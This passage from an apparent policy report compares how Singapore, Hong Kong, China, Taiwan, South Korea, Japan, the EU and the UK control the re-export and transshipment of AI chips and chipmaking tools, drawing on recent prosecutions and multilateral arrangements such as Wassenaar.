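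In mid-November a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges, including acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Shi held senior posts at two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from fraud. Five individuals and six companies were in court, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). No conviction had been publicly reported by early December.

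#### Why charge deception?

Public reports give no official reason why prosecutors charged fraud rather than an export offence, but comparing the two laws suggests several. Breaking American export law is not in itself a crime in Singapore. To convict under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, prosecutors would have to prove that the servers were on Singapore's own list of controlled goods and left without a permit, or that the exporter had reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The charge could fail if the exporter had a permit or if the chips in the servers were slow at 64-bit calculations.

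Fraud doesn't depend on the servers' specifications or where they went. Section 424A of the Penal Code, as the legal website LawPlayer reproduces it, covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, whether or not the representation was material. Nor does the offence require an identifiable victim, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act* explains. This matters here because Dell or Super Micro may have received the full price for every server. (A sister offence for contracts, section 424B, has the same maximum penalty.)

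Fraud also carries a much longer maximum sentence, and its proceeds can support further charges against people who never spoke to the suppliers.

| Offence | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving strategic goods without a permit, first conviction | 2 years | S$100,000 or three times the goods' value, whichever is greater |
| Moving strategic goods without a permit, later convictions | 3 years | S$200,000 or four times the goods' value, whichever is greater |
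| Fraud by false representation | 20 years | No stated limit |
| Acquiring the benefits of crime, as charged in November 2026 | 10 years | S$500,000 |

The export law allows fines of up to three times the value of the goods. If the 917 servers had cost $300,000 each, a price the police have not given, the fine could reach about $825 million. Actual penalties have been much smaller. WorldECR's *Singapore fines company $1.1m for unlicensed drone exports* reports that Hydronav, a Singapore company, paid about S$1.13 million for two unlicensed exports, while its sales manager paid S$35,000 and a director paid S$45,000. Singapore Customs can also settle an offence out of court for up to S$10,000.

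Charging fraud lets Singapore support US controls without adopting them. US rules give suppliers a reason to ask who will use a server. A buyer who expects to be refused has a reason to lie, and Singapore can prosecute the buyer for it. But this only works if the supplier asks and the buyer lies. A company that meant to use its servers when it bought them, then decided a year later to sell them to China, made no false statement at the time of purchase. A prosecution that starts after the servers have left Singapore also doesn't recover them.

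The Act also lets officials share information collected under it with a foreign authority investigating an offence involving strategic goods, provided that this would not harm Singapore's essential interests. Whether a server is on the list can therefore affect what Singapore shares with American investigators.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a separate customs territory from mainland China and licenses "strategic commodities" under its own regulations. The Trade and Industry Department issues the licences and the Customs and Excise Department enforces them. A shipper needs a licence to import, export or transship anything on the main control list. Goods that stay on the ship or aircraft need one only if they are on a shorter list of more sensitive items. The most serious violations carry an unlimited fine and seven years in prison.

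Hong Kong's rules are stricter than Singapore's for cargo that changes planes. The crate in the first example flew from Taiwan to Singapore through Hong Kong, and US law treated Singapore as its only destination. But if the H200 server inside is on Hong Kong's control list, it needed a Hong Kong licence as soon as workers unloaded it, even if it left the same night. That list draws on the same international lists as Singapore's. Hong Kong also licenses imports, so its officials should have a record of who brought in listed servers. Malaysia's trade minister says his government lacks such a record.

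Hong Kong has a strict licensing law, but its government says it implements only UN Security Council sanctions and has no legal authority to enforce unilateral ones, including those imposed by the United States. When a yacht linked to a Russian businessman under Western sanctions anchored in the harbour in October 2022, Chief Executive John Lee said officials could not act without a legal basis.

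Most cases involving AI chips depend on whether the restriction is a UN measure or a unilateral one. A 2017 UN resolution bars sales of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, so Hong Kong would have to stop an H200 server bound for Pyongyang, but no UN measure bars the same server from going to an internet company in Shenzhen. Hong Kong officials can still refuse a licence under their own law, but they can't seize the server solely because it lacks an American licence.

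The United States stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate export destination in 2020, and its chip rules count Hong Kong as part of China. A Hong Kong bank with no mainland owners or customers therefore faces the same licence requirement as a company in Beijing. A US licence for Hong Kong alone would depend on local officers to stop servers at the mainland border, which US law would not oblige them to do.

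### China's own re-export controls

Article 45 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies the law to the transit, transshipment and re-export of controlled items, and to exports from bonded zones. The terms don't match Singapore's. In Chinese customs law, "transit" goods cross the country by land, while goods that stay on their original ship or aircraft are in "through shipment". A logistics company that copies a customs term from one country's forms to the other's could easily use the wrong one.

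China has no general ban on moving a foreign AI server through its ports. An H200 server shipped through Shanghai to another country would need a Chinese licence if it matched an entry on China's control list, or if the exporter knew or should have known of a threat to Chinese national security or a link to terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A missing US licence would not matter under Chinese law.

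China's Export Control Law mentions re-export without defining it. But regulations on dual-use items, in force since December 2024, allow the Commerce Ministry to require permission when a foreign company transfers specified Chinese-origin goods, foreign products containing them, or foreign products made with Chinese technology. This closely follows the American approach, which is also based on a product's origin, its content and the technology used to make it.

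#### The October 2025 rare-earth rules

The ministry first used this power broadly in October 2025, for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. Under the new rules, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain foreign-made products to another country if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value:

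Chinese share = (value of listed Chinese-origin rare-earth content ÷ value of the finished product) × 100

Suppose a Japanese company makes a batch of magnets worth $100,000 from materials that include $500 of Chinese dysprosium.

500 ÷ 100,000 × 100 = 0.5%

The batch would need Beijing's permission to go to a toolmaker in South Korea. The usual US allowance is 25%, which is 250 times China's 0.1%. The Chinese rules also covered products made abroad with certain Chinese rare-earth technology. Beijing would review applications case by case if they were linked to making advanced chips or to AI with potential military uses.

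China suspended these rules for a year as part of its trade truce with the United States. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Commerce Ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the ministry was negotiating a broader trade deal at the time. A separate licensing requirement from April 2025, for seven other rare earths including dysprosium, remains in force. The Japanese company may therefore still need a licensed Chinese supplier for its dysprosium, even though it doesn't need a licence to sell the magnets.

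Another Chinese measure, from December 2024, generally barred exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials. It also held companies in other countries responsible for passing Chinese-origin supplies to American buyers. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the general ban is suspended until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on supplying US military users was never suspended. A Singapore trader who resells Chinese gallium to an American defence contractor therefore still risks breaking Chinese law.

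### When US and Chinese law conflict

China also has several laws against complying with foreign restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars anyone from implementing, or helping to implement, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. A Chinese company that loses business as a result of such measures being implemented can sue for damages in a Chinese court. Under separate "blocking rules", the Commerce Ministry can order Chinese companies, including the local subsidiaries of foreign groups, not to comply with foreign measures that stop them from trading with third countries.

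The ministry also keeps an "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that it can bar from trading with or investing in China. A company can be listed for, among other things, cutting off normal business with Chinese firms. In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating it over an alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang. PVH was subject to a US law that restricts imports from the region.

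Beijing has applied the same argument to AI chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules. The Chinese ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measure might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

Now suppose the Singapore distributor gets its servers from American suppliers and has a profitable subsidiary in Shenzhen. A Hangzhou company has ordered 100 H200 servers for its own data centre in Johor. The sale needs a US licence, and BIS will probably refuse it.

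| What the distributor does | US law | Chinese law | Singapore law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers without a US licence | Violation | No objection | No offence if it has a permit and has lied to nobody |
| Refuses because the customer is Chinese | Compliant | The customer could sue, and the ministry could list the distributor | No offence |
| Applies for a US licence and waits | Compliant | Some risk if the delay breaks the contract | No offence |

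A Chinese court would not necessarily rule against the distributor for refusing the sale. The November 2026 destination requirement applies to most buyers in Malaysia, so refusing on that ground looks less discriminatory than refusing because of where the customer is headquartered. But American buyers are exempt, and the headquarters test applies to this sale anyway, so a Chinese judge could easily find that the US measures treat Chinese companies differently.

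The distributor can reduce the risk by making delivery conditional, in the original contract, on every government licence the sale needs. If a licence were refused, it could then withhold delivery under the contract's terms rather than cancel the order because Washington objected. This would help it defend against a claim for breach of contract, but wouldn't necessarily protect it from the Commerce Ministry.

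The distributor depends on American suppliers, so it will probably refuse the sale and accept the risk to its Shenzhen business. A trader with most of its assets in China has the opposite incentive. Singapore leaves the choice to the companies, but its government helps those affected by US restrictions and Chinese rare-earth controls with advisories and outreach programmes, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026).

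If the rare-earth rules return in January 2027, companies further up the supply chain will face a similar problem. A Japanese magnet maker might have to tell Beijing which chip plant its products are for, while its American customer might consider that too sensitive to share.

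## Shipping onward from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the EU and the UK

Singapore and Hong Kong mostly handle chips made elsewhere. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and parts of Europe produce chips, memory or chipmaking machines, so their officials can control the first sale by licensing the exporter. They rely mainly on licence conditions and buyers' promises to control what happens afterwards. They do not generally claim, as the United States does, that their law still applies when a foreign seller later resells the goods.

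### What a buyer's promise can do

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. It often includes a promise not to resell or re-export the goods without consent. The exporter submits it with the licence application, and officials assess whether it is credible.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a controlled inspection tool to a chip plant in Malaysia, whose owner promises not to resell it. Two years later the owner sells the tool to a factory in Wuhan. The Japanese exporter has probably committed no offence if it had good reason to believe the promise. The Malaysian owner has broken its promise, and the Wuhan factory never made one, but Japanese prosecutors would struggle to show that a sale between Malaysia and China was a crime under Japanese law. Japan can refuse future licences for the Malaysian plant. This is a serious threat to a business that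 needs Japanese spare parts for the next fifteen years, but not to a shell company that wanted only one delivery.

A certificate is more effective when the buyer's own government backs it. Taiwan issues such certificates to its importers under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). To change the declared use or user later, an importer needs permission from the Taiwanese authorities and must show approval from the original exporting country's government or the original exporter. An importer that sells the goods inside Taiwan must notify the buyer of the terms in writing. The exporting country therefore keeps some influence over the goods after they leave, but a Taiwanese agency enforces the terms on Taiwanese territory, which avoids disputes over extraterritorial law. This only works where the importing country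 has a similar system, which Indonesia, for example, does not.

The main penalties for exporting controlled goods without permission fall on the exporter:

| Jurisdiction | Main agencies | Longest prison term | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration, customs | 5 years, only for "restricted regions" | NT$3 million |
| South Korea | Trade ministry, customs | 5 years, or 7 if the aim was to spread weapons | 3 or 5 times the goods' value |
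| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, customs | 7 years, or 10 for goods linked to weapons of mass destruction | ¥1 billion for a company |
| Netherlands | Customs, fiscal investigators | 6 years | About €100,000, with higher limits for companies |
| United Kingdom | HM Revenue and Customs | 10 years | Unlimited |

### Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls. It still bases its control list on theirs and adopted the EU's dual-use list in 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. Taiwanese law calls the listed goods "strategic high-tech commodities". Exporters need a permit, which normally lasts six months, and must truthfully declare the end use and end user.

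If the goods first came from a country whose law requires consent to re-export, the Taiwanese exporter must normally submit that consent too. American licences therefore have some effect in Taiwan, as they do in Malaysia and Singapore, but only for listed goods that Taiwan imported. The provision does not cover a server built in Taiwan around a TSMC chip, because Taiwan treats it as an ordinary export.

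#### Why sending AI chips to China is not a crime

Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), sending strategic goods to a "restricted region" without permission is a crime. A company that sends them anywhere else without permission faces an administrative fine, a suspension of trading rights for up to a year, or the loss of its registration as an exporter.

Taiwan's list of restricted regions includes China, but only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment and not for chips, according to a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster (許, 2026, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*). By contrast, IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities* lists semiconductors, circuits and chips among the goods that Taiwanese companies may not export to Russia or Belarus.

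Taiwanese officials who learn of a planned sale of AI servers to China warn the seller that the sale may break American rules, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026). They can go to court only if the seller has broken a Taiwanese law.

Exporting a server on the general list to China without a permit is unlawful even when it isn't a crime, and the exporter risks the administrative penalties. But the newest servers may not be on that list. If Taiwan uses the same computing-speed entry as Singapore, a server with eight Nvidia B300s scores far below the threshold. Unless another entry applied, its exporter would need a permit only if the end use were suspicious or the buyer were listed.

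The transit rules have a similar gap. The Act requires permission for "specific" strategic goods that pass through a Taiwanese port, or wait in a bonded warehouse or free trade zone, on the way to a restricted region. The applicant needs a certificate from the exporting country's government and an assurance of end use. Customs officers can detain goods that arrive without permission. Because China's entry covers only chipmaking equipment, H200s transferred between planes in Taipei on the way to Shanghai apparently need no permit.

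#### The Huawei and SMIC listing

Taiwan can also restrict sales to named buyers. In June 2025 it added 601 parties to its entity list, including Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. That brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

Taiwanese companies need government approval before shipping anything to a listed party. The Taipei Times (2025) expected the listing to cut off at least some of the plant-construction technology, materials and equipment that the two companies bought from Taiwan. The listing also covers several Huawei units abroad, including in Japan and Germany. It probably had little effect on finished AI chips, because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 under American pressure. It also doesn't cover Chinese buyers who aren't listed, or stop a trader from buying for Huawei without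 disclosing it.

The general list has also grown. In November 2025 the government proposed new entries, including chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. Local manufacturers would need licences to export them, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Hamamoto, in *Taiwan SHTC List*, counts 18 additions and dates them to 11 February 2026. They are advanced 3D printers, chipmaking and inspection tools, and quantum computers, so the gap for AI servers remains.

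#### The Keelung server case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. The defendants included a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors say the group produced false paperwork stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan.

ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the alleged routes:

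| Servers | Route | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Reached China |
| 16 | Directly to China | Reached China |
| 8 | Through Japan, then Hong Kong | Reached China |
| 56 | Declared for Japan | Stopped in Taiwan |

Prosecutors didn't charge an export offence even for the 16 direct shipments, where they had no secret onward journey to prove, which shows how little the export law could do. Eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, and the ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (三立新聞網, 2026) adds that the charges over the distributor's assets come under the Securities and Exchange Act and involve three defendants, which suggests that two of the eight face both sets of charges.

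Breach of trust is an offence against an employer. According to the prosecutors' document, sales of high-end AI servers require a strict review, and staff must visit any customer that orders more than eight. An employee who helps a customer evade those checks betrays the company. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and are seeking five-year sentences for him and three others.

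The criminal case therefore depends on the suppliers' compliance procedures, which exist largely because of American law. Like Singapore's fraud charges, it would have been little use against a company that owned its servers outright and did not lie to anyone.

*搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reports an alleged profit of more than NT$600 million (about $18 million), or roughly $250,000 for each server that reached China. The total is 200 times the largest fine in the Foreign Trade Act. In mid-November, *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (三立新聞網, 2026) put the figure above NT$680 million. No verdict had been publicly reported by then.

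#### The plan to list AI chips

In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) notes that he gave no start date. The new rules may cover all customers in China, not only companies on the entity list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* quotes Kung linking the change to commitments in this year's trade agreement with the United States, which cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

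At a hearing on 2 November, legislators discussed a new Article 13-2 that would name certain chips, materials, components and equipment in the Act itself. The proposal would also raise penalties, require confiscation of illegal profits, and add a clause against routing goods through third countries. A law professor at National Tsing Hua University argued that the ministry could fill the gap in the list simply by announcing a longer one for China.

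The professor seems right about the list. The Act already lets the ministry announce which goods and regions it covers, and the five-year prison term would then apply without an amendment. A notice is also easier to update when Nvidia releases a new chip. But the ministry can't raise a statutory fine by notice, and NT$3 million is about a third of the price of one H200 server.

*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry plans to align local rules with the US foreign direct product rule. It isn't clear how closely Taiwan will copy the American rule. Taiwan might only list the chips that the rule covers, or it might claim authority over Taiwanese-made chips after they have left Taiwan, which would be a much bigger step.

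### South Korea

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic items". The list of these items follows international control lists and covers many chipmaking tools and some powerful computers, but the government does not appear to have published an entry modelled on 3A090.

The Act controls unlisted goods through a "situational licence", the Korean version of a catch-all control. An exporter needs one if it knows or suspects that the buyer will use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, or if the trade ministry tells it to get one. South Korea has used this mechanism more aggressively against Russia and Belarus, requiring licences for more than a thousand kinds of ordinary industrial goods. It could do something similar for AI chips going to China without a new Act, though that would be much harder politically.

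Transit and transshipment through Korean ports and airports sometimes require a permit too, mainly when someone knows of a weapons link or the ministry has warned of one. Officials can order a suspicious shipment to stop. An H200 server changing ships in Busan on its way to an online retailer in Hangzhou would normally be allowed through.

Once goods leave South Korea, its control over them depends on the end user's signed statement and the conditions of the export permit. US rules add further restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, most of which is made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Since December 2024, a US foreign direct product rule has restricted sales of the more advanced types to China, so a Korean company shipping Korean-made memory from South Korea may need US permission even when the Korean government requires none.

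### Japan

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. Exporters can send this equipment to 42 friendly countries and regions under simpler procedures, but need an individual licence to send it to China. In January 2025 the government proposed adding more tools and some advanced chips, and new entries took effect later that year.

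Japan relies heavily on written pledges. For many sensitive goods going to countries other than its closest partners, the foreign end user must sign a pledge that states the intended use and promises not to pass the goods on without consent. The exporter collects the pledge and often has to report problems. As in the Wuhan example, the foreign company can break the pledge without committing an offence that Japan can easily prosecute.

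#### The October 2025 catch-all revision

Japan's older catch-all control for conventional weapons required exporters of unlisted goods to get a licence only if the ministry told them to apply, except when they were shipping to countries under a UN arms embargo. Since 9 October 2025, exporters of certain more sensitive unlisted goods have had to check for themselves whether the buyer might use the goods to develop or make conventional weapons.

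The revision also narrowed the catch-all's exemption for friendly countries. The ministry can now require a licence for unlisted goods going to one of these countries if it suspects that somebody will send the goods on. This helps prevent diversion, because a trader supplying a forbidden buyer may well start by ordering Japanese goods to an address in a trusted country.

Under Japan's catch-all control, an exporter sending unlisted chips to an e-commerce company in Hangzhou still needs a licence only if there is some connection to weapons or the military, so the control does not cover Chinese AI in general. In the Keelung case, a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan allegedly helped to move eight servers on to Hong Kong. If those servers were not on Japan's list, a Japanese official at the airport could have stopped them only if there was such a connection or a false customs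 declaration.

Cargo that only lands temporarily in Japan on the way to another country is mostly exempt from licensing, except for arms and for goods with a suspected link to weapons of mass destruction.

### The European Union

EU Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in all 27 member states. It requires a licence to export listed dual-use goods from the EU, and has a catch-all for unlisted goods connected with weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, military use. But each state issues its own licences, runs its own investigations and sets its own penalties. The Regulation requires only that these penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

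A November 2025 update to the EU's common list added quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. Exporters of AI accelerators have to check each product against the new thresholds because the EU entries may not match the US entry, 3A090.

The EU's definition of an export also covers some re-exports. If a trader in Rotterdam imports an American server and later ships it to China, EU law treats the shipment to China as an export, whoever made the server. Goods that only pass through the EU, for example by changing ships in a free zone, count as transit and need no general licence. Officials can stop listed goods in transit if they suspect the goods are intended for one of the weapons or military uses in the catch-all. The rule for brokers is similar, although member states may widen it.

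Goods move freely inside the EU, apart from a short list of very sensitive items. A German company can send a listed server to a buyer in another member state without a licence, but it must state on the invoice that the server will need one to leave the EU. A buyer who intends to send it to China can then try to export it through the customs office with the fewest inspectors. This is the usual objection to leaving enforcement to the member states, and a common control list does not address it.

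#### Dutch lithography controls

The Netherlands matters because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government has never allowed one to be exported to China. The older deep ultraviolet immersion machines have been a harder question. They can also make fairly advanced chips if the operator repeats some steps.

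From 1 September 2023 the Netherlands required a licence to export the better immersion machines outside the EU. It used a power in Regulation 2021/821 that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security, and it named no country. The test was partly about overlay, meaning how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer beneath. The smaller the error, the better the machine:

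| ASML machine | Overlay error in the control | Dutch licence required from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nanometres or less | September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | More than 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres | September 2024 |

Before September 2024, the United States had extended its own rules to the two older models when they were going to certain advanced Chinese plants. ASML, a Dutch company shipping from the Netherlands, therefore had to apply to the US government for export licences. The September 2024 change moved those applications to the Dutch government, which added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

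After licensing the export of an ASML machine, the Dutch government can still stop it, but only until the machine leaves the country. In 2023 it partly revoked a licence for two newer models, which affected a few Chinese customers. It couldn't have recalled machines those customers had already installed. For installed machines, the government relies on the end user's statement and the customer's need for ASML.

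The European model of licensing the exporter and keeping the customer dependent on the supplier suits lithography machines much better than it would suit H200s. An immersion machine is the size of a bus, arrives in many crates and needs specialists to install it. A plant that bought one second-hand from Korea would have to find parts and engineers for years, and ASML could tell from the serial number where the machine was supposed to be. An AI server needs only electricity, cooling and a network connection.

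The national measure also had a territorial gap. It applied to exports from the Netherlands, but a machine could move freely to Germany. If its German owner then sold it outside the EU, the Dutch rule did not automatically apply, although German officials could use the Dutch list to require a licence. Adding more equipment to the common EU list is the better solution because every member state must then apply the same requirement.

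### The United Kingdom

The UK kept most of the EU system after Brexit and now updates its own control list. In April 2024 it added several semiconductor and quantum technologies. The Export Control Joint Unit issues licences, and HM Revenue and Customs investigates breaches. Companies that report an unintentional breach can often pay a settlement instead of going to court.

British law exempts many goods in transit or transshipment from licensing, on conditions. The goods must stay on the ship or aircraft, or travel under a single transport document, and must leave within 30 days. Their final destination must have been set before they left the first country, and they must have left that country lawfully. Because of this last condition, a smuggled shipment is also illegal in Britain, but only if the smuggler broke the law of the country it came from. A server that left Taiwan in breach of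 American law but not Taiwanese law would seem to meet the condition. Arms, goods bound for some destinations, and goods that the trader knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction need a transshipment licence regardless.

The UK's "trade controls" cover people who arrange deals between two foreign countries. For the most sensitive weapons, they apply to British citizens anywhere in the world, which is closer to the American approach than most UK export law is. But they apply to the person arranging the deal rather than to the goods, and they mainly concern arms. A British consultant in Dubai who arranges a sale of H200s from Malaysia to China would normally need no UK licence unless there was a weapons link.

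The standard British end-user undertaking is also narrower than a general ban on resale. The buyer promises not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction, and not to pass them on if it knows or suspects that someone else will use them for that purpose. British officials try to judge the risk of diversion before they grant the licence, and have been reluctant to demand promises they have few means of enforcing.

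### One resale under two laws

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells ten B300 servers to a data-centre company in Jakarta in December 2026. It gets the necessary US licence and declares the buyer honestly. The Indonesian company uses the servers for a year, loses its main customer, and sells them to an online retailer in Hangzhou that has no known military connection.

The resale is legal under Taiwanese law because the seller is Indonesian, the servers are in Indonesia, and the original declaration was true when the exporter made it. Taiwanese officials can ask the exporter for documents on the "eventual movement" of any listed goods, but they can't prosecute the Indonesian company for the resale. US law treats the same sale as a re-export to China. It requires a licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial, and the Indonesian company breaks US law if it ships without one.

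If Taiwan added AI chips to its control list for China, shipping them there directly would be a crime, and the proposed clause on third countries could cover a Taiwanese exporter who used Jakarta as a cover. Taiwanese law would still not apply to a foreign owner who later decided to send the chips to China, unless Taiwan also adopted the American principle that jurisdiction follows the product.

### Should these countries align with the United States?

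The Keelung case is the best argument for closer alignment. Taiwan had the suspects, the paperwork and 56 of the servers, but prosecutors still had to rely on charges of forgery and disloyalty to an employer. A local export offence would let them charge the export itself. It would also work against exporters that have no American suppliers to lose.

Aligning with US controls can also give a government back some authority over its own exporters. When the Netherlands imposed its own controls on the two older immersion machines, ASML dealt with Dutch officials instead of American ones. The United States now exempts the Netherlands from some licence requirements for chipmaking tools, partly because the Netherlands has its own controls. If a government refuses to act, the United States may regulate its companies anyway.

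The opposite worry is that a country will enforce decisions it had no part in. *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports a Taiwan-based researcher's view that Taiwan should examine the companies Washington listed before 2022 to find gaps, but shouldn't adopt every American designation automatically. American policy also changes quickly, and it now treats an H200 sent to China from Taiwan more strictly than one sent from the United States. If Taiwan copied that distinction, its courts could jail an exporter for sending China a chip that Washington was willing to license for shipment from the United States. If Taiwan banned all H200 exports to China on behalf of the United States, its rule would be stricter than the American one.

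Taiwan has its own reasons for caution. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and condemned the listing of Huawei and SMIC. Investors are also worried, and shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2% and 4.4% on the day the June plans became public. In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, but reversed the decision two days later.

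For toolmakers, the argument is mostly about market share. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 and around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's. American competitors complain that looser foreign rules let these companies win orders that US law bars American companies from filling. European and Japanese companies answer that every lost sale helps a Chinese toolmaker to replace them. Both claims can be true. Sales to China stayed high after the 2023 controls partly because Chinese plants were stockpiling and buying older machines that remained legal, so those figures aren't evidence that further restrictions would cost toolmakers little revenue.

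In practice, the systems differ most in how they treat servicing. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted the support that American citizens and residents can give advanced chip plants in China, whatever machine they are working on. That month, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Dutch law controls listed parts, software and technology, but it restricts an engineer's work mainly where there is a weapons or military link. A Dutch engineer without US citizenship or residence could therefore keep repairing a machine that an American colleague could not service.

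Governments that want to slow China's chip production have good reason to close this gap, because the machines already installed there lose accuracy without maintenance. But servicing visits also show toolmakers where their machines are and what they are producing. A complete ban would end those visits and push Chinese plants towards local repair companies. Licensing maintenance plant by plant would keep that source of information, but the Dutch, Japanese and American authorities would have to agree on which plants to cut off.

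## Choosing between voluntary notification and binding restriction

An agreement between governments on which Chinese chip plants to cut off could be a treaty, a memorandum or an informal understanding among officials. The form determines the consequences of breaking the agreement, and the same is true of commitments made by companies. A reseller that breaks a promise to its supplier may lose the supplier, while one that breaks a condition of a US licence also risks a fine and a ban on receiving American exports.

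The table starts with the instruments that are easiest to ignore.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | What information passes | Who can punish a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political commitment | Governments, but not legally | Varies; often a licensing decision | Refusals and some approvals, or nothing | Nobody, beyond diplomatic complaints |
| Trade-agreement clause | Governments, once it is in force | Depends on the clause | Often none | The other government, usually through trade measures |
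| Company undertaking | The company that signs it | Usually resale or a change of use | Whatever the contract requires | The other party, by suing or ending supply |
| Statutory notice | Anyone the law covers | A planned shipment that meets the law's test | Goods, parties and route | National prosecutors |
| Licence | The licence holder and others acting under it | Any shipment that needs one | Goods, parties, use and any later reports | The licensing agency and prosecutors |

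### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, dates from 1996. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War body in which each Western member could veto another's sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar members have no veto, but they agree on common control lists and tell one another about some of their licensing decisions.

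For goods on the general dual-use list, each government reports twice a year, in aggregate, the licences it has refused for buyers in non-member countries. If it refuses a licence for goods on a shorter list of more sensitive items, it should tell the other members within 30 days if possible, and within 60 at the latest. The notice identifies the buyer, the goods, the quantity, the stated use and the reason for refusal. Members also report their approved sales of sensitive goods to non-members twice a year, in aggregate.

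Suppose Japan refuses to license a sensitive machine for a company in Jakarta, which then orders the same machine from the Netherlands. Dutch officials can read the Japanese notice and ask Tokyo why it refused, but they can still approve the sale. If they do so within three years of the refusal, which diplomats call "undercutting", they are expected to notify the other members. Japan can complain at the next meeting in Vienna but can't block the sale.

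These commitments are only politically binding because the arrangement is not a treaty. Under its founding document, each member decides for itself whether to approve or refuse a sale, and no court or agency can penalise a government that reports late or not at all. The control lists have more force because members write them into national law. A German exporter who violates the EU's version of the list, for example, can go to prison.

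Wassenaar notices are less useful for AI chips than the number of members suggests. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and China are all outside the arrangement, so if Singapore refuses a permit for a server going to Malaysia, it does not have to notify anyone. Every member, including Russia, must agree before an entry is added to the control lists. Judging by the national lists that follow Wassenaar's, the entry for powerful computers covers an H200 server but not one with the newer B300 chips. A government that refused to license a B300 server under a purely national rule might therefore not have to report the refusal.

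*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Wassenaar alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as a model for controlling the computing power used to train AI. Wassenaar is by far the weakest of the three for that purpose because it depends on governments reporting their own decisions, while the treaties have inspectors who can visit a site.

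### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI.

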